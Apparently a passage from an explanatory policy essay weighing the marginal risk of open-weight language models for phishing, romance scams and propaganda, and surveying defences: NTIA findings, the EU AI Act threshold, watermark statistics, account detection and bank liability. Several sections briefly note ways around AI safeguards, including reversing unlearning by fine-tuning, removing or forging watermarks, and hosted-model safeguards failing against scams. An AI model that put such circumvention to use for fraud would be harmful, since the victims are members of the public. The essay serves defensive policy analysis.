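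The evidence was much stronger for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA concluded that open image models had increased this harm beyond what hosted models and photo editing made possible. One of the models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, so a restriction on large models would not have covered the clearest case of harm.

NTIA also expected restrictions to slow research on safety and bias and to push investment abroad, and they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as free speech. NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models trail hosted ones, and define warning signs that would justify intervention.

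NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that the evidence for a restriction may appear only after somebody has released a model with the dangerous ability. The government could then restrict later models, but people would still have copies of the one already released.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, and NTIA used its definition of the term. The paper tried the method on seven published studies of misuse, including Hazell's on spear phishing and Musser's cost model of propaganda. The table shows how fully those two studies covered each step.

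| Step | Hazell, phishing | Musser, propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would misuse the model, and how? | Covered | Covered |
| 2. How much harm happens without open models? | Partly | Partly |
| 3. How well do existing defences work? | Missing | Missing |
| 4. What do open models add, given those defences? | Missing | Missing |
| 5. How easily could defenders respond? | Partly | Partly |
| 6. What does the analysis assume? | Missing | Covered |

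Hazell described unskilled criminals who have a language model write their emails, but did not examine whether those emails get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. He did not show that propagandists need more of it or that it influences readers, and he left out the cost of running fake accounts. Kapoor and colleagues stress that such gaps don't make a study wrong, but a study with these gaps can't by itself establish that open models have made society less safe. Only one of the seven studies covered all six steps.

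Later research fills in some of the gaps for phishing. Kapoor and colleagues gave email filters as an example of a defence that works whoever wrote the message, but the university's filter at Braunschweig missed nearly all the phishing emails that researchers tested against it. This suggests a weakness in existing defences (step 3), but not necessarily an added risk from open models (step 4), because the filter may miss human-written emails just as often. Click rates are better evidence for step 4. Employees with information online clicked on the local models' personalised emails 1.8 times as often as on standard ones. Open models therefore seem to help a fraudster who would otherwise send everyone the same text, but they add much less for one who could get personalised emails from a hosted model.

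Step 4 still gives a low result for influence operations. CopyCop's sites published far more after they adopted language models, but almost nobody shared the additional articles.

The answer therefore depends on what open models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating hosted models as a safe baseline, since users get around their safeguards too. But when they applied their method to sexual images made without consent, they found that open models posed considerable marginal risk and that there were few good defences.

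Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. That is a reason to check their conclusions, although readers can easily verify their criticisms of Hazell and Musser from those papers. The paper also admits that its method can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

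### Small additions and no way back

The main objection to this approach is that each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing, a point Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make about successive releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If each of ten new models made some type of fraud 5% more profitable than the model before it, the fraud would end up 63% more profitable than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never find an increase of more than 5%. The obvious remedy is to also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the last year before good open models existed.

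The second objection is that developers can't take back a model once they publish it. When the risk is uncertain, holding a model back keeps both options open, because they can still publish it later. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

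How much a delay achieves depends on what other developers do. The LLaMA leak defeated Meta's own restrictions within about a week. In 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which its staff deliberately trained the model for malicious tasks. They concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

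Both objections matter for abilities that open models don't have yet, but they matter very little for short fraudulent emails and political posts, because anyone who wants a model that can write these can already get one. Another such model adds almost nothing, even when measured against a fixed date, unless it is also better at something else.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on open models. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must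 evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

GPT-3-level models fall well short of that threshold. A common estimate of the calculations C needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training data. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. LLaMA-13B needed about 7.8 × 10²², less than a hundredth. The gap is deliberate, because the Act reserves the category for models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it would have trouble arguing that GPT-3 belongs in that group today.

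Lowering the threshold would do little to reduce fraud, because the duties apply to companies that supply models, and a fraudster who downloads one isn't a supplier. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model takes on a supplier's duties only if the changes significantly affect its abilities, range of uses or systemic risk. A criminal who made such changes would be unlikely to report them to EU regulators.

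The United States has moved further from restrictions since the NTIA report. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable federal framework specifically covered the development or release of open-weight models, leaving only voluntary guidance from the government's standards institute. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the US government now sees advanced open models as strategically valuable. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). GPT-3-level models are far less capable than the models this arrangement would cover.

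China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and hosted models. Özcan and colleagues say they mostly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

### A framework from an open-weight developer

Developers have also started to write rules for themselves. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a voluntary framework on behalf of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers may publish a green model's weights in full, but should release a yellow model's weights in stages or only to approved users, and withhold a red model's. Before they classify a model, they should test what a capable attacker could do with it after removing its safeguards.

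Z.AI followed a similar procedure for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. The company then offered it as a hosted service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The framework covers only models near the frontier. For models well below it, Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation and industry self-governance, which in practice puts a GPT-3-level model in the green zone. They again argue from marginal risk that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply.

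If models are measured against the frontier and the best hosted models improve quickly, a model that called for intensive testing this year could qualify for the light treatment in two years, although it would be as dangerous as before. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to review cumulative trends and consider how well society can defend itself. They don't say how to measure either, so a developer that is keen to publish has a lot of room to judge in its own favour.

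### Limits on the next models, and what they would cost

People who want limits on open weights are mostly not trying to withdraw GPT-3-level models that are already public. Petropoulos and colleagues propose release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. In the most sensitive fields, they would give the weights only to verified users. They worry mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

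For fraud and influence operations, the next level of capability would be a model that can run a romance scam for weeks or manage a propaganda network without supervision. Delaying the release of such a model's weights could help a little. Open models that fit on a home computer trail the best hosted ones by about a year, so a rule that doubled the gap would give banks and platforms another year to prepare. But hosted models can already win a stranger's trust over a week-long conversation, and their safeguards did nothing to stop this in Gressel and colleagues' trial. The delay would hardly affect scam companies that are satisfied with ChatGPT.

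Supporters of openness say that limits on release would sacrifice many benefits. A clinic can run an open model on patients' notes without sending them to another company, and a bank can check customers' messages for fraud in the same way. Small firms can build products without paying for a hosted model or depending on a competitor. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves. Outsiders can also inspect an open model directly. Kapoor and colleagues add that an open model stays available for scientists who want to repeat an experiment, while companies regularly retire hosted ones.

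Open models have clearly benefited research, because much of what is known about machine-written propaganda and fraud comes from studies that used them. Hackenburg and colleagues could compare the persuasiveness of 22 models of different sizes only because they could fine-tune them all in the same way. Open models also let Czybik and colleagues keep employees' profiles on their own machines.

The economic benefit is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither figure measures the benefit of open-weight models specifically. They also report nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, but some presumably call a hosted model.

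### Defences at each stage

Goldstein and colleagues sorted defences against machine-written propaganda by the four things an operation needs: a model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and readers who believe it. Fraud also needs a payment. Nearly all the defences that still work after someone downloads the weights target distribution, belief or payment.

| Stage | Defence | Does it work if the user already has the model? |
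|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Filtered training data | No |
| Access | Accounts, bans, staged release | No |
| Distribution | Watermarks | Rarely |
| Distribution | Detecting coordinated accounts | Yes |
| Belief | Warnings and media literacy | Yes, but the effect is probably small |
| Payment | Bank checks and liability | Yes |

Developers can try to keep a model from learning anything dangerous by removing harmful material from its training data. This is one of the most durable safeguards for open weights, since fine-tuning can't easily add knowledge the model never had. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole technical fields, such as the biology needed for a weapon, but doesn't produce lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had no useful effect even on technical knowledge.

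Fraud and propaganda are among the hardest misuses to prevent by filtering training data, because they rely on ordinary writing, such as reminders to pay an invoice and angry opinions about politicians. A model trained without such writing would be useless for office work.

Developers have also tried to make a trained model forget some of what it has learned. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, users can reverse this "unlearning" by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that governments could control access to AI hardware. Such controls might slow down someone who wants to train a large model, but no government could keep propagandists from buying the ordinary laptops that run small ones.

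At the access stage, a provider can ban people from a hosted model, but this does little to hinder large operations once a comparable open model exists. The websites that distribute open models can block further downloads, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, though they can't recall copies already downloaded. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that host models as the main remaining points of control. They also report that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone modifies it and uploads the new version.

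### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text. One common method divides the possible next word fragments into two halves at every step, using a secret rule, and nudges the model towards one half. Readers notice nothing. Someone who knows the rule can count how many fragments come from the favoured half and compare the total with what chance would produce. For a text of T fragments, of which G are favoured, the difference in standard deviations is

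$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

Suppose a watermarked model picks a favoured fragment 75% of the time. An article of 400 fragments would contain about 300 favoured ones, compared with 200 in human writing. A difference of ten standard deviations practically never happens by chance. A social media post of 40 fragments would contain about 30, compared with 20 in human writing, a difference of only 3.2 standard deviations. If a platform flagged every post with at least 30, it would catch somewhat more than half of the watermarked posts, but it would also flag about one in 900 human ones, or around 11,000 false alarms in ten million posts by real people.

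Watermark detection works well on articles but poorly on the short posts that GPT-3-level models write best. A platform could improve detection by adding up the watermark counts from all of an account's posts, provided that one watermarked model wrote most of them.

More importantly, nobody has to use a watermarked model. A hosted provider can mark everything its model generates, but someone running a model locally can leave out the software that adds the mark. Developers are working on watermarks in the weights themselves, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove these by fine-tuning or editing the model. The LLaMA files from 2023 contain no such mark, and no later rule can add one to the copies people already have.

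The *International AI Safety Report* update warns that people can also remove, weaken or forge watermarks with fairly simple methods. A propagandist could, for example, add a fake watermark to a genuine leaked document to make it look machine-written. Watermarks are still useful for catching careless people who keep using hosted models, and the propagandists found using ChatGPT show that there are many of them. But a missing watermark is not evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the text.

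### Finding the accounts

Platforms can look for networks of fake accounts without knowing what wrote their posts. Language models have made identical wording a less useful clue, but others remain, such as accounts that were registered in a batch, share a connection or always post within minutes of each other. Users of 4chan noticed Kilcher's bot because of its flag and the hours it posted, and Recorded Future kept finding CopyCop's websites through shared servers even after the network had its own model. Consistency of persona is another possible clue, but it is still untested.

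Removing accounts also imposes a cost that operators can't escape by changing models. If n is the number of posts in a campaign, k the number an account publishes before the platform removes it, and a the price of a new account, the accounts cost

$$\text{cost of accounts} = \frac{n}{k}\,a$$

The University of Cambridge puts the average price of verifying a US account at 26 cents. At that price, verification for Musser's campaign of ten million posts would cost $26,000 if each account lasted for 100 posts, and $260,000 if each lasted for ten. The second figure is almost four times the $67,000 that monitoring by a hosted provider could add in the example with a slightly worse open model. It is also an underestimate, because the operator has to build an audience for each new account.

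Platforms may not be able to remove accounts that fast without also removing real people. Detection is weakest when the people who spread the content are genuine. The influencers who made CopyCop's stories popular have real followers, and a platform that bans them has to defend restricting their political speech.

### Readers and victims

The last stage that Goldstein and colleagues describe covers efforts to make people harder to fool, such as media literacy campaigns and software that helps readers check claims. These work equally well against text from a hosted model, a local model or a person, so open weights do not make them obsolete.

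The available evidence suggests that warnings have modest effects. Braunschweig's employees were warned a week before the phishing exercise, and about one in ten still clicked on the local models' emails. A general warning is easy to forget by the time a plausible conference invitation arrives. But in Gressel and colleagues' trial, nearly all the volunteers could identify the AI once they knew there was one. A specific warning at the right moment, such as a message from a dating site when a new contact first mentions an investment, might therefore work better than a general one. It wouldn't help against a human scammer unless it also described the scam.

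General distrust is also harmful. NTIA notes that people who know convincing fakes exist start to doubt genuine material, which helps politicians who want to dismiss a real recording. A campaign that teaches people to believe nothing would achieve some of what propagandists want.

### Stopping the payment

Banks have a last chance to stop a fraud after the victim has believed a fraudulent email. They can check that the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, delay an unusual transfer, or phone the customer. The name check is relevant to fake invoices because a fraudster who can copy a supplier's writing style usually can't open an account in the supplier's name.

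Liability rules give banks a reason to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most individuals who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so a bank that opens an account for a fraudster bears part of the loss. The banking association UK Finance recorded about 20% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only about 2%. Because the rule was in force for just the last three months of 2024, these figures are weak evidence of whether liability reduces fraud.

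The hypothetical romance-scam gang from the trials of AI-written scams kept $25,000 before costs and made a profit of $1,500 when people did all the typing. Banks could have eliminated that profit by stopping 6% of the victims' payments. With a model doing nine tenths of the typing, the profit was $21,750, and banks would have to stop 87% of the payments to eliminate it. Payment checks work whichever model the gang uses, but when text is cheap, banks have to stop far more payments just to bring the profit back down to $1,500.

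When each victim loses a very large sum, the cost of typing messages hardly affects the scammer's profit, and payment checks would have to stop almost every payment to make the scam unprofitable. The checks would still save money for every victim whose payment they stopped.

Fraudsters can also avoid the banks. The British rule covers transfers between accounts in the United Kingdom, not payments abroad or in cryptocurrency. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. A bank can still question a customer who suddenly sends their savings to an exchange, but it can't recover the money once it has been converted to cryptocurrency.

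Liability could also extend to online platforms that carry fraudulent content. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would make platforms compensate banks for reimbursing fraud victims if the platforms had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. These rules could matter more than any rule about who may download a language model, because Europol blames advertisements on large social networks for much of Europe's investment fraud. Their weakness is that someone has to report the advertisement first, and a fraudster with a local model can write a new one in seconds.
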